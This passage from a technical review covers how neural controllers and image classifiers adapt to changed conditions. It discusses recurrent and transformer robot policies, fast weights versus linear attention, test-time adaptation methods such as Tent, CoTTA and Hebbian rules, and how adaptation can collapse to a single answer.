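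Suppose the lean is 0.1. The first push is −0.07 and the next lean is 0.106, so the estimate is $(0.106 - 0.12)/(-0.07) = 0.2$. The second push is −0.371, which halves the lean to 0.053. The controller adapted after one step without any change to its formulas.

A recurrent network can be trained to do something similar. *MetaLoco* (Zargarbashi, Di Giuro and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to two 2016 papers, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Duan and colleagues, who called their method RL². Both groups used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on many related environments, with its past states, actions and rewards as inputs. The same weights had to work in every environment, so the network did best if its activations represented which environment it was in. In RL², the activations also carry over from one attempt to the next, so a failed attempt can improve a later one.

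### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) split this inference between two networks that they trained separately. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), controls a four-legged robot called the A1.

The first stage takes place in a simulator, where the physics is known exactly. A vector $e_t$ of 17 numbers describes the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder $\mu$ compresses these into a code $z_t$ of eight numbers, and a policy $\pi$ uses the code along with the robot's state $x_t$ and its previous action:

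$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the code comes to hold whatever information about the physics helps the robot walk.

A real robot does not have access to $e_t$, so in the second stage another network, $\phi$, learns to estimate the code from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. This history should help because the same command produces a different movement under a heavy load or on ice. The simulator supplies the correct code, so training minimises $\|\hat{z}_t - z_t\|^2$. During this stage the robot walks using the network's estimates, including the bad early ones. The training data therefore include stumbles, which helps to prevent the compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell described.

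On the real robot, the policy runs 100 times per second and the estimator 10 times per second, with all weights frozen. Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with other methods in simulation:

| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true code | 76.2 |
| RMA | 73.5 |
| Training on varied physics, with no estimate | 62.4 |
| Estimating the 17 physical quantities directly | 56.5 |
| RMA policy without its estimator | 52.1 |
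| Searching for a good code by trial and error | 41.7 |

Removing the estimator lowered performance by 21 points, but this drop overstates the estimator's value because the policy had trained with a code as one of its inputs. RMA beat a policy that never had a code by 11 points, which is a fairer comparison. Estimating the physical quantities directly worked less well, perhaps because different combinations of them can have the same effect on the robot. Searching by trial and error was too slow because the physics changed about once per second.

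Most of these test conditions were within the training ranges, but some were slightly outside them. Loads, for example, went up to 7 kg in testing and 6 kg in training. The real robot faced larger shifts, and carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. Without the estimator, it stopped moving forward above 8 kg but rarely fell. It crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs. In one run that the researchers analysed, the estimated code changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed while the robot was on the oil. The robot also walked down stairs in 70% of trials, although it had not trained on stairs. Most indoor figures come from only five trials per condition.

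Even RMA needs time to respond. For half a second after a sudden change, its history still contains data from before the change. Its estimate can start to shift earlier, but the leaning robot had only about half a second before it could no longer recover.

### Domain randomization and its limits

RMA depends on domain randomization. If training covers wide enough ranges of friction, mass and other properties, the real robot is just one more variant. But a policy with no memory must respond the same way to every variant that produces the same sensor readings. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) points out that this makes the policy conservative, because it has to choose actions that are safe for the least capable robot.

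Without memory, the leaning robot must use the same response $u = -kx$ for every motor strength $g$, and each step multiplies the lean by $1.2 - gk$. If motor strength varies from 0.5 to 1.5, the best compromise is $k = 1.2$, which leaves up to 60% of the lean after each step. A controller that knew $g$ could remove all of the lean in one step. If the weakest motors have a strength of only 0.1, no single $k$ works for every robot, because the weakest needs $k$ above 2 and the strongest needs it below 1.47. Wider randomization can therefore make memory necessary.

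Recurrent networks need randomization too. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that without it, these networks tend to overfit to the simulator's physics. This may explain why Leung and colleagues' real robot barely moved when controlled by an LSTM trained without randomization. The lack of randomization also makes that result weaker evidence against fixed weights in general.

Adaptation can also make things worse when the controller was not built for the kind of change that occurs. Suppose the leaning robot's motors are at full strength, but a steady wind adds 0.05 to the lean at every step. If the lean starts at 0.1, the original response would keep it there. The controller that estimates motor strength instead treats the wind's effect as a change in the motors. Its successive estimates are 0.29, 0.80, 1.76 and −3.84. The last would mean that the motors had reversed, so the fifth push is in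 the wrong direction, and after seven steps the lean is 0.40. A network trained with both wind and weak motors could use a longer history to tell them apart.

### More bodies and longer memories

Zargarbashi and colleagues trained a GRU on 32 randomly generated four-legged robots and tested it on 40 others. The GRU's hidden state had only 16 numbers. For comparison, they also trained a network with no memory and one that received the last 16 observations as extra input.

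The GRU earned the most reward at every speed and after every sudden change in body mass, but its lead over the memoryless network was only about 0.5% to 5%. It also kept the body steadier, with an average sideways tilt of 1.1 to 1.4 degrees, compared with 2.2 to 3.2. The network with the extra observations did worst, perhaps because it was too small to use them. A memoryless policy trained on a single robot failed on the others, so varied training seems to have mattered more than memory here. The study did not test a plastic network.

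Memory mattered more when the robots' bodies varied more. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a transformer on randomly generated two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots. A six-layer version can use up to 18 seconds of past states, including those from before a fall. The researchers tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it had not been trained on, and measured progress towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1.

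| Controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Transformer with a short memory, given a description of the body | 0.78 |
| GRU | 0.37 |
| Transformer trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 |

On TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, LocoFormer scored 0.87 at first and 0.96 after practice. The short-memory transformer scored 0.07 even though it was given a description of the body, so the description did not make up for the missing history. The GRU, which was trained the same way as LocoFormer, scored 0.09 or less on four of the five two-legged robots. An LSTM or GRU is therefore a poor measure of the best that fixed weights can do, although most of the plasticity experiments used one or the other.

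When Liu and colleagues doubled the ranges of randomization, robots stayed up longer when LocoFormer had more time to adapt. They also locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, and it switched to walking on the other three legs. Training had not included a locked knee, but it had included large variations in joint limits, and a locked knee is much like a joint with almost no range of motion.

Eschmann and colleagues also rely on broad training. They trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors (drones with four propellers), then trained one recurrent network with only 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. It flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, adapting within milliseconds. They chose the training range to include virtually every realistic quadrotor, so the network may rarely have to fly an out-of-distribution drone. This is a good way to prevent failures,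 but we learn little from it about how the network would behave on such a drone.

More recent work has applied fixed-weight adaptation to harder flying tasks. In *Adaptive Aerial Loco-Manipulation Policy Learning via LLM-Assisted Proactive Task Generation* (2026), a drone hovered while its moving robot arm shifted the drone's centre of mass. Its average position error was 3.17 cm with a fixed network that used recent measurements and motor commands, compared with 15.55 cm with a conventional controller. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) reports that a recurrent policy reached the place shown in a target photograph in 21 of 25 flights, although it had never trained in the test arena and 31% of the camera frames were lost.

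None of these newer studies settles the comparison with plasticity, and the direct comparisons disagree. The LSTM of Palm and colleagues achieved much of the plastic network's gain, but on HalfCheetah the plastic networks clearly beat an evolved GRU. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* also favours plasticity. In its Acrobot test, the mass of the pendulum's lower part doubles. With fixed weights, the High-mid networks had not solved 66% of episodes by step 300. Plasticity cut this to 40%, with the best setting for each network chosen afterwards. These networks were recurrent, but they were grown from random numbers and had not been trained to adapt through their activations.

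### When activations act as weights

Leung and colleagues describe a GRU as having "many plastic weights", although only its hidden state changes in use. That wording is loose, but the distinction between weights and activations depends partly on how the calculation is described. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that the same calculation can be described in terms of either.

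Suppose that frozen weights turn each input into three vectors: a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. A separate matrix $W$ starts at zero and changes at every step:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

Each entry of $W$ changes by the product of one element of the value and one element of the key. This is Hebb's product rule, with the key as the input activity and the value as the output activity. Now multiply the matrix by the query:

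$$W_t q_t = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\right) q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_t)$$

The left-hand side describes a plastic network applying its current weights. The right-hand side describes a fixed-weight network that stores past keys and values and sums the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The latter computation is *linear attention*, a simplified form of the mechanism in transformers.

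For example, suppose the key $(1, 0)$ has the value $(2, 1)$ and the key $(0, 1)$ has the value $(-1, 3)$. For the query $(0.8, 0.2)$, attention gives $0.8 \times (2, 1) + 0.2 \times (-1, 3) = (1.4, 1.4)$. The plastic matrix has rows $(2, -1)$ and $(1, 3)$, and multiplying it by the query also gives $(1.4, 1.4)$.

Ordinary transformers apply a softmax to the matches, so the identity does not hold exactly for them. Their list of keys and values also grows with every input, whereas $W$ stays the same size.

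It is therefore more informative to compare methods by how many numbers can change in use, and by what rule, than by whether those numbers are called weights. On this view, Niu and colleagues had a good reason to group hidden states with the other changeable parts of a model. The GRU in *MetaLoco* had 16 changeable numbers, while Leung and colleagues' plastic network had 4,352. A linear-attention matrix with 64-element keys and values has 4,096. Miconi and colleagues argue that an ordinary recurrent network is at a disadvantage because it must use the same neurons for storage and computation. Linear attention avoids this problem, even though most people would call it a fixed-weight method.

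The rule matters as well as the amount of storage. Schlag and colleagues point out that keys with $d$ elements allow at most $d$ associations without interference. Simple addition also handles change badly. If the key $(1, 0)$ represents a leg command and its value is the resulting movement, an injury might change the correct value from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$. Adding the new association gives $(2, 2)$, which is wrong both before and after the injury. Schlag and colleagues instead use an error-correcting rule:

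$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The network looks up the value stored under the key, then moves it towards the new one. With $\beta_t = 1$ and a key of length 1, the new value replaces the old one completely, giving $(0, 1)$. The network sets $\beta_t$ itself, so it can learn during training when to overwrite old information.

Even gradient descent can take place in a network's activations. In *Adaptive Behavior with Stable Synapses* (2024), the activity of one network encodes the changes that gradient steps would make to another network's weights. This let a simulated four-legged robot adapt while navigating, without any weight updates.

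Some recent sequence models have layers whose inner weights change during use, by Hebbian rules or by gradient steps. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) tested such transformers on CIFAR-FS, where a network has to classify images from classes it was not trained on. When the researchers switched off the signal that controls Hebbian learning, accuracy fell to 29.6%, close to the 28.9% of a transformer without plasticity. The inner weight changes therefore helped with new classes. New classes are only one kind of shift, and the result may not carry over to foggy images or damaged robots.

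How long a change lasts still matters in practice, because restarting a robot usually erases its activations but can leave changes to its weights intact. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a real quadrotor that adapts through both. When the wind switched to a direction the system already represented, a fixed policy recovered in about one second by updating its estimate of the conditions, while a method that had to refit its wind model took about five. The researchers also updated the policy's weights with data from repeated flights, and the improvements carried over to later flights.

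## Updating perception models on unlabelled test data

Unlike the quadrotor, which can learn from its own flights, an image classifier in use gets no feedback on its predictions, so it needs a substitute signal to update its weights. Niu and colleagues list several: the network's confidence in its predictions, their agreement across altered copies of an image, the network's performance on a side task with known answers, and its own predictions reused as labels. Researchers call this kind of updating *test-time adaptation*.

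### Recomputing normalization statistics

The simplest method takes no gradient steps. Many image networks contain *batch normalization* layers, which rescale each channel (the output of one filter) in two stages:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma \bar{x} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and training sets the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. A frozen network keeps the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ it recorded in training, while the adapted network recalculates them from each batch of test images.

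Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clear images, and haze halves every value and then adds 3. A value of 3, one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 4.5. Under the old statistics, that is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The hazy images have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so under the new statistics the value is again one standard deviation above the mean, and the effect of the haze is completely removed. The new statistics can't undo pixel noise in this way, because noise changes each value differently.

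In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) measured the benefit on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five levels of severity. At the highest severity, a frozen network misclassified 40.8% of the images, and recomputing the statistics reduced this to 17.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, the error fell from 67.2% to 42.6%.

The method needs a reasonably large and varied batch. If every image in a batch shows a frog, the features that frogs share become part of the mean, and the layer subtracts them.

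### Lowering the entropy of predictions

Tent itself also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Its substitute for the missing labels is the *entropy* of the network's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. For each batch, Tent recomputes the statistics, makes its predictions, and then moves every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy:

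$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta}$$

The new statistics help with the current batch, while the gradient step helps only from the next batch onwards. The gradient step changes only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. All other weights stay fixed because they hold all that the network retains from its training data, and Wang and colleagues worried that changing them could make the network diverge from that training.

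Lowering the entropy of a prediction can make it better or worse. In a two-class prediction, raising the favoured class's probability from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.33 (using natural logarithms), whether that class is right or wrong. The usual training loss, $-\log p$ for the correct class, falls by 0.25 if the favoured class is right and rises by 1.10 if it is wrong. The change therefore reduces the average loss only if the favoured class is right more than 81% of the time.

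Sharpening a prediction does not change which class it favours, so accuracy can improve only because many images share the same parameters. Take three images of one class, with logit gaps of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.2 in favour of the correct answer. The network gets the first two right and the third narrowly wrong. Let a shared parameter $b$ add the same amount to every gap. A gradient step on the total entropy changes $b$ by

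$$\Delta b = \eta \sum_i g_i\,p_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the gap for image $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability of the correct class. With $\eta = 1$, the three images contribute 0.22, 0.12 and −0.05, so $b$ rises by 0.29. The third gap becomes 0.09, and the network now gets all three right. With gaps of −1.5, −0.5 and 0.2, the same step would turn the only right answer into a wrong one. The method helps when the network is mostly right, although repeating the step on images of one class would eventually make the network give that answer to everything.

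Wang and colleagues found that lower-entropy predictions on corrupted CIFAR-100 images were more often correct. Images with the least certain predictions are unreliable for updating, like the third image in the example, which moved $b$ in the wrong direction. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes that work on EATA, a later method, found that updating on high-entropy images can hurt performance.

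Tent reduced the error to 14.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 37.3% on CIFAR-100-C. Recomputing the statistics accounted for 23.5 points of the 26.5-point reduction on CIFAR-10-C, so the gradient steps added only 3. In this comparison, the networks adapted to the test images before being scored on them, which a system in use cannot do. On ImageNet-C, which applies the same corruptions to ImageNet photographs, Tent adapted as the images arrived and averaged 44.0% error over all severities. A frozen network trained on specially chosen noise averaged 50.2%, but did better than Tent on the noise corruptions.

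### Side tasks and slow teachers

Test-time training, which Sun and colleagues published in 2020, relies on a side task whose labels can be generated automatically. For instance, a program can rotate an image by 90 degrees and train the network to predict the angle. During ordinary training, the network learns image classification and the side task, using the same early layers for both. For each new image at test time, a gradient step on the side task updates these shared layers, and the network then classifies the image.

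The method assumes that what helps with the side task also helps with classification. Predicting how far an image has been rotated is a poor side task for satellite photographs, which have no natural way up. Wang and colleagues point out that too much progress on the side task can also interfere with classification. Developers have to build in the side task during training, so they cannot apply the method to a finished network. In the comparison on CIFAR-10-C, the method's error was 17.5%, about the same as from recomputing the statistics alone.

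CoTTA, from 2022, is intended for conditions that keep changing with no signal when one ends and another begins. It keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student takes gradient steps to match the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

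With $\alpha = 0.99$, if a student weight rises by 1 and stays there, the corresponding teacher weight rises by only 0.01 after the first step and by 0.63 after 100 steps. A few bad updates therefore have little effect on the student's targets. CoTTA also resets a small random selection of weights to their original values at each step. If it reset 1% each time, a weight would drift for an average of 100 steps between resets.

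These safeguards take a lot of time and memory. In *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on all 15 corruptions in sequence, at the highest severity. On ImageNet-C, the frozen network's error was 61.0%, Tent's was 46.6% and CoTTA's was 45.1%, but CoTTA took nearly three times as much time and memory as Tent. For low-contrast images, CoTTA's error was 65.2%, worse than the frozen network's 49.7%. On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA did no better than recomputing the statistics.

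### A Hebbian rule in the first layer

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Modulated Hebbian Learning for Fully Test-Time Adaptation*, applied a synaptic plasticity rule to the same problem. They reasoned that blur and noise mainly disturb the edges and colours that a network's first layer detects, while the features that define a dog or a car stay the same. A rule that adjusts the weights using only the inputs might therefore repair the first layer.

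The units in this layer compete. If $u_k$ is the weighted input to unit $k$, its output and weight changes are

$$y_k = \frac{e^{u_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{u_l/\tau}}, \qquad \Delta w_{ik} = \eta\, y_k\,(R\,x_i - u_k w_{ik})$$

where $x_i$ is the input on connection $i$, $R$ is a constant set to 1, and $\tau$ controls how strong the competition is. As in Oja's rule, the second term in the brackets stops the weights from growing without limit. The factor $y_k$ makes the units with the strongest response learn fastest. With two units, weighted inputs of 2 and 1, and $\tau = 0.5$, the outputs are 0.88 and 0.12, so the first unit's learning rate is in effect about seven times the second's.

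Tang and colleagues found that the Hebbian layer helped by itself, but not enough to compete with the best existing methods. They therefore added another layer, between the Hebbian layer and the classifier, which takes gradient steps to lower the prediction entropy. They call this layer a neuro-modulator, but unlike the neuromodulation in *Backpropamine*, it does not scale the Hebbian updates. The results below are therefore for a local rule combined with a method much like Tent. They are error rates on CIFAR-10-C for a 26-layer network, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

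| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 16.8 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 36.6 |
| Recomputed statistics | 19.7 | 22.7 | 25.4 | 28.8 |
| Tent | 17.1 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 25.8 |
| Test-time training | 14.0 | 17.2 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| DUA | 13.6 | 16.2 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| Hebbian rule and entropy steps | 14.4 | 16.4 | 18.5 | 21.7 |

Every form of updating slowed the rise in error. Between severities 1 and 4, the frozen network's error rose by 19.8 points, Tent's by 8.7 and the Hebbian method's by 7.3. But DUA, which only adjusts the normalization statistics, did as well as the Hebbian method, so this test gives no particular reason to prefer a synaptic rule.

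The Hebbian method did better on ImageNet-C. At severity 4, the error was 81.6% for the frozen network, 70.5% for DUA, 60.2% for Tent and 56.8% for the Hebbian method. This was a weak network, wrong on 49.1% of images even with the mildest change in brightness. Recomputing the statistics alone also gave an error of 60.2%, so Tent's entropy steps added nothing on average, as one might expect when most predictions are wrong.

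Nearly half of the Hebbian method's lead over Tent at this severity comes from low-contrast images:

| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 84.9 | 95.4 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| Recomputed statistics | 53.3 | 55.9 | 60.2 | 72.3 |
| Tent | 56.1 | 59.5 | 71.6 | 91.4 |
| Hebbian rule and entropy steps | 52.8 | 54.8 | 59.2 | 67.3 |

The frozen network had already failed at the mildest severity. Tent prevented that failure but then failed abruptly, with its error rising by 32 points between severities 2 and 4. Its entropy steps account for about half of that rise, since the error rose by only 16 points when the network just recomputed the statistics. Adaptation can therefore move an abrupt failure to a higher severity without removing it.

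The Hebbian method is also fast. Tang and colleagues report that it took 12 seconds on one set of noisy CIFAR-10 images, compared with 8 for Tent and 2,955 for test-time training.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recomputing batch statistics does not work when images arrive one at a time, and each gradient step then depends on a single image. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026), Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues present SEGA, a method for this case. It covers about 10% and then 20% of each image with random blocks and measures how much the prediction's entropy changes. A large change suggests that the prediction depends on fragile details. SEGA skips roughly the 20% of images with the smallest changes, because the network has little to learn from them. It trains the network on the rest to give confident predictions that agree across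 the full and partly covered versions. It also restores the original weights when the changes in entropy stay unusually large.

The next table gives error rates at the highest severity. The first two rows come from Chen and colleagues and are for images that arrive in batches. The other two come from Doloriel and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Frozen | Tent | Best method without an outside teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
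| ImageNet-C, batches | 61.0 | 46.6 | 40.4 (SANTA) |
| CIFAR-10-C, batches | 42.6 | 20.8 | 19.4 (DeYO) |
| ImageNet-C, single images | 55.8 | 43.8 | 37.1 (SEGA) |
| CIFAR-10-C, single images | 28.2 | 24.4 | 10.8 (SEGA) |

The two studies used different frozen networks, so their results don't show that single images are easier. On ImageNet-C, both studies used a vision transformer, which normally has layer norms instead of batch normalization. Layer norms have no stored statistics to replace, so Tent's gain there comes from its gradient steps. Those steps helped even though the frozen networks were wrong more than half the time. Requiring a network to be mostly right is therefore too strict when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, a network that is right 39% of the time is still far better than chance, and its errors can be spread over many classes.

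SEGA updated only 0.03% of the parameters but took about five times as long as the frozen network. Doloriel and colleagues also tested it on fish photographs with the same artificial corruptions. The frozen network's error was 28.9%, while SEGA's fell from 22.5% on the first pass through the images to 11.2% on the fifth, so the benefit of its updates accumulated, at least on repeated images.

### An outside teacher

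A network that learns from its own predictions can reinforce its own mistakes. Test-time distillation adds a second model whose mistakes are likely to be different. Chen and colleagues used a large version of CLIP with frozen weights as this teacher. By itself, CLIP was slightly worse than the frozen classifier on ImageNet-C, with 64.1% error against 61.0%, so simply copying it would be a poor strategy. Their method, CoDiRe, combines the two models' logits, with this weight on CLIP's:

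$$\lambda = \frac{e^{c_{\text{CLIP}}}}{e^{c_{\text{CLIP}}} + e^{c_{\text{network}}}}$$

where $c$ is each model's confidence. If CLIP is 90% confident and the network 50%, CLIP gets a weight of 0.60. Neither model can ever get more than 0.73, so one overconfident model cannot completely override the other. The network then takes gradient steps towards the combined prediction. Other terms lower its entropy and keep the mix of predicted classes in each batch plausible.

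CoDiRe cut the error on ImageNet-C to 39.3%, 5.8 points below CoTTA, in about half the time. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 12.8%. Part of the gain requires no learning, because CoDiRe also uses a blend of the two models' predictions as its final answer. Blending alone, with no gradient steps, lowered the ImageNet-C error from 61.0% to about 52%. Removing the term that trains the network to copy the blend raised CoDiRe's error only from 39.3% to 40.7%, although another term still used CLIP's predictions. The teacher model seems to help at least as much by contributing to the final prediction as by training the network.

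### A few labels

If somebody can label a few images, the network no longer needs a substitute signal. The next question is how to use so few labels well. Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking*, developed AURA, which meta-trains on sequences of changing images to find which combinations of weight changes are useful. In use, it adjusts only a short list of numbers $z$, 500 of them in the CIFAR tests, and a trained map $G$ converts these into the weights of the classification layer and some normalization layers:

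$$z \leftarrow z + K\,(y - f_{G(z)}(x))$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the correct label and the network's prediction. The matrix $K$ comes from a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity. It makes the correction larger when the current estimate of $z$ is less certain.

In the main test, a mixture of six corruptions changed gradually over 1,000 steps, with 100 images per step. ROID, a recent method that uses no labels, adapted to all 100 images at each step.

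| Method | Labels per step | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 41.8 | 37.4 |
| ROID | 0 | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| Ordinary gradient steps on the labels | 15 | 22.4 | 33.2 |
| AURA, linear map | 15 | 14.3 | 26.7 |
| AURA, nonlinear map | 15 | 9.8 | 23.0 |
| AURA, nonlinear map | 5 | 10.2 | 26.3 |

Ordinary gradient steps with 15 labels did worse than ROID with none, so AURA's advantage comes from its meta-training as well as from the labels. That meta-training used the same six corruptions. When Gerson and colleagues tested AURA on kinds of corruption absent from meta-training, it did no better than ROID, despite using labels. AURA's error was 10.0% and ROID's was 9.9%, compared with 17.1% for the frozen network.

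Gerson and colleagues also tested sudden shifts, which matter most for abrupt failure. They switched to a new corruption, kept it for 40 updates with 15 labelled images each, and repeated this for five corruptions. With the nonlinear map, the average error was 42.4% just after a switch, 23.3% after 10 updates and 17.7% after 40, a reduction of 58%. This reduction is relative to AURA's own error just after the switch, so it measures recovery rather than an advantage over a frozen network.

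About three-quarters of the improvement came in the first 10 updates, but these used 150 labelled images. A car entering fog would have no labels for the images it captures. Radio receivers, AURA's other test case, do have labels, because transmitters regularly send them known signals. But their error rate rose from 0.07% of bits with six known signals in every frame to 4.5% with six in every fifth frame.

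### Shifts on which updating gives little

Updating helps little when corruption is mild. At severity 1 on CIFAR-10-C, recomputing the statistics raised the 26-layer network's error from 16.8% to 19.7%, perhaps because a single batch gives noisier estimates than the whole training set. Networks that are more accurate when frozen also benefit less. Tang and colleagues tested a stronger network with a frozen error of 12.9% at severity 4, and the Hebbian method lowered this by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 14.9 for the weaker network.

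Updating gives less predictable results when the style of the images changes. Chen and colleagues trained a network on artworks from OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, and tested it on clip art, product pictures and photographs. The frozen network got 62.3% right. Every method that relied on the network's own predictions did worse, from 62.0% for the best to 48.5% for CoTTA. CLIP scored 78.7% with its weights frozen, and CoDiRe scored 80.4%. On PACS, a similar test with cartoons, photographs and sketches, Tent raised accuracy from 73.7% to 80.9%, but frozen CLIP scored 98.2%. Choosing a model with broader training improved accuracy far more than updating the narrower one.

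Tent can make a network worse if it starts out mostly wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on house numbers and tested it on handwritten digits, Tent lowered the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. When they swapped the two datasets, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Unlabelled images do not contain the information needed to adapt to some shifts. Pure concept shift, for instance, leaves the inputs unchanged, so the images cannot reveal it. The survey by Maharana and colleagues covers only covariate shift. If a network has learned a shortcut and confidently labels an empty hillside as sheep, lowering the entropy of its predictions will strengthen that mistake.

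## How models that keep updating break down

If an update strengthens a wrong prediction, the network is more likely to make the same mistake on the next image, and the next update strengthens it again. This is a feedback loop, like the runaway growth of weights under Hebb's rule. In a classifier, it can end in *adaptation collapse*, where the network gives nearly the same answer to every image.

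### From a slight bias to a single answer

A two-class example shows how this can happen suddenly. Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and every image has a logit gap of 1 in favour of its correct class. The network is then always right, with 73% confidence. A shared parameter $b$ adds to the gap in favour of A, and each step lowers the entropy of one A image and one B image:

$$\Delta b = f(1+b) - f(1-b), \qquad f(g) = g\,p\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

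If $b$ is exactly zero, the two images cancel out. If $b$ starts at 0.1, the A image has slightly more influence, and $b$ grows by about a fifth per step. It reaches 0.32 after six steps and passes 1 on the twelfth, when the network starts to label every image as A. Accuracy stays at 100% for eleven steps and then drops to 50%.

With gaps of 3 instead of 1, the same bias shrinks by about 15% per step. The bias shrinks when the gap is above about 1.54, or 82% confidence, and grows when it is below. In this example, lowering entropy is therefore safe while the network's signal is strong, but unstable once a shift has weakened it.

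Severe shifts also make the network's own labels less reliable. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, compared the last-layer features of corrupted images with the classifier's weights for each class. The features of misclassified images had moved away from the correct class's weights and towards those of a wrong class, and the difference grew as the corruption became more severe.

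*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) analyses a simple classifier that learns from such labels. The classifier represents each of two classes by a bell curve and moves the curve's centre towards the average of the inputs it has assigned to that class. Suppose the centres are at 0 for A and 10 for B, and a random 10% of the inputs labelled A are really B. The centre of A drifts to 1 and stays there unless the error rate changes. If the error rate rises to 20%, the centre moves to 2. Once every input is labelled A, the centre is at 5, the middle of all the data. Hoang and colleagues imposed the errors in their simulation, so the theory explains the effect of a rising error rate but not its cause.

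### What triggers collapse

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Tent on ImageNet-C under conditions that are common outside benchmarks. Images arrived one at a time, in class order, or with 15 kinds of corruption mixed together. The networks used batch normalization, group normalization or layer normalization. Group and layer normalization calculate their statistics from each image separately, so the other images in a batch don't affect them.

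| Normalization and test | Severity | Frozen accuracy (%) | Tent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, one image at a time | 5 | 18.0 | 0.1 |
| Batch, class order | 5 | 18.0 | 2.1 |
| Group, class order | 5 | 30.6 | 22.0 |
| Group, mixed corruptions | 5 | 30.6 | 13.4 |
| Layer, class order | 5 | 29.9 | 47.3 |
| Layer, mixed corruptions | 5 | 29.9 | 16.5 |
| Layer, mixed corruptions | 3 | 53.8 | 70.2 |

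With 1,000 classes, an accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing. Batch normalization is especially fragile because it needs large, varied batches. Changing the type of normalization helps but does not remove the problem. On mixed corruptions, the same method raised the layer-norm network's accuracy by 16 points at severity 3 and lowered it by 13 points at severity 5. Averages can also hide individual collapses. With images in class order, the layer-norm network scored 47.3% overall but only 1.4% on one kind of noise, where the frozen network scored 6.7%.

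### Warning signs

Niu and colleagues also recorded the gradients in a group-norm network as it collapsed on noisy images. The gradients first grew much larger, then fell almost to zero. At severity 3, where the network did not collapse, they stayed in a stable range. Recovery is unlikely once the gradients are near zero. In the two-class example, $p(1-p)$ approaches zero as the network becomes certain, so further updates hardly change it, even if every answer is wrong.

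Another sign, which they call *feature inequity*, appeared earlier. The researchers averaged the features of a batch and had the network classify the average. If the network treats the classes evenly, it should be very uncertain about this mixture. Inequity measures how far the prediction is from equal probabilities:

$$I = \log C + \sum_c p'_c \log p'_c$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $p'_c$ is the probability given to class $c$. With ten classes, $I$ is 0 for a uniform prediction and 2.3 for a certain one. It grew at an accelerating rate early in the failed run. Correlations between features rose sharply only when the collapse was under way.

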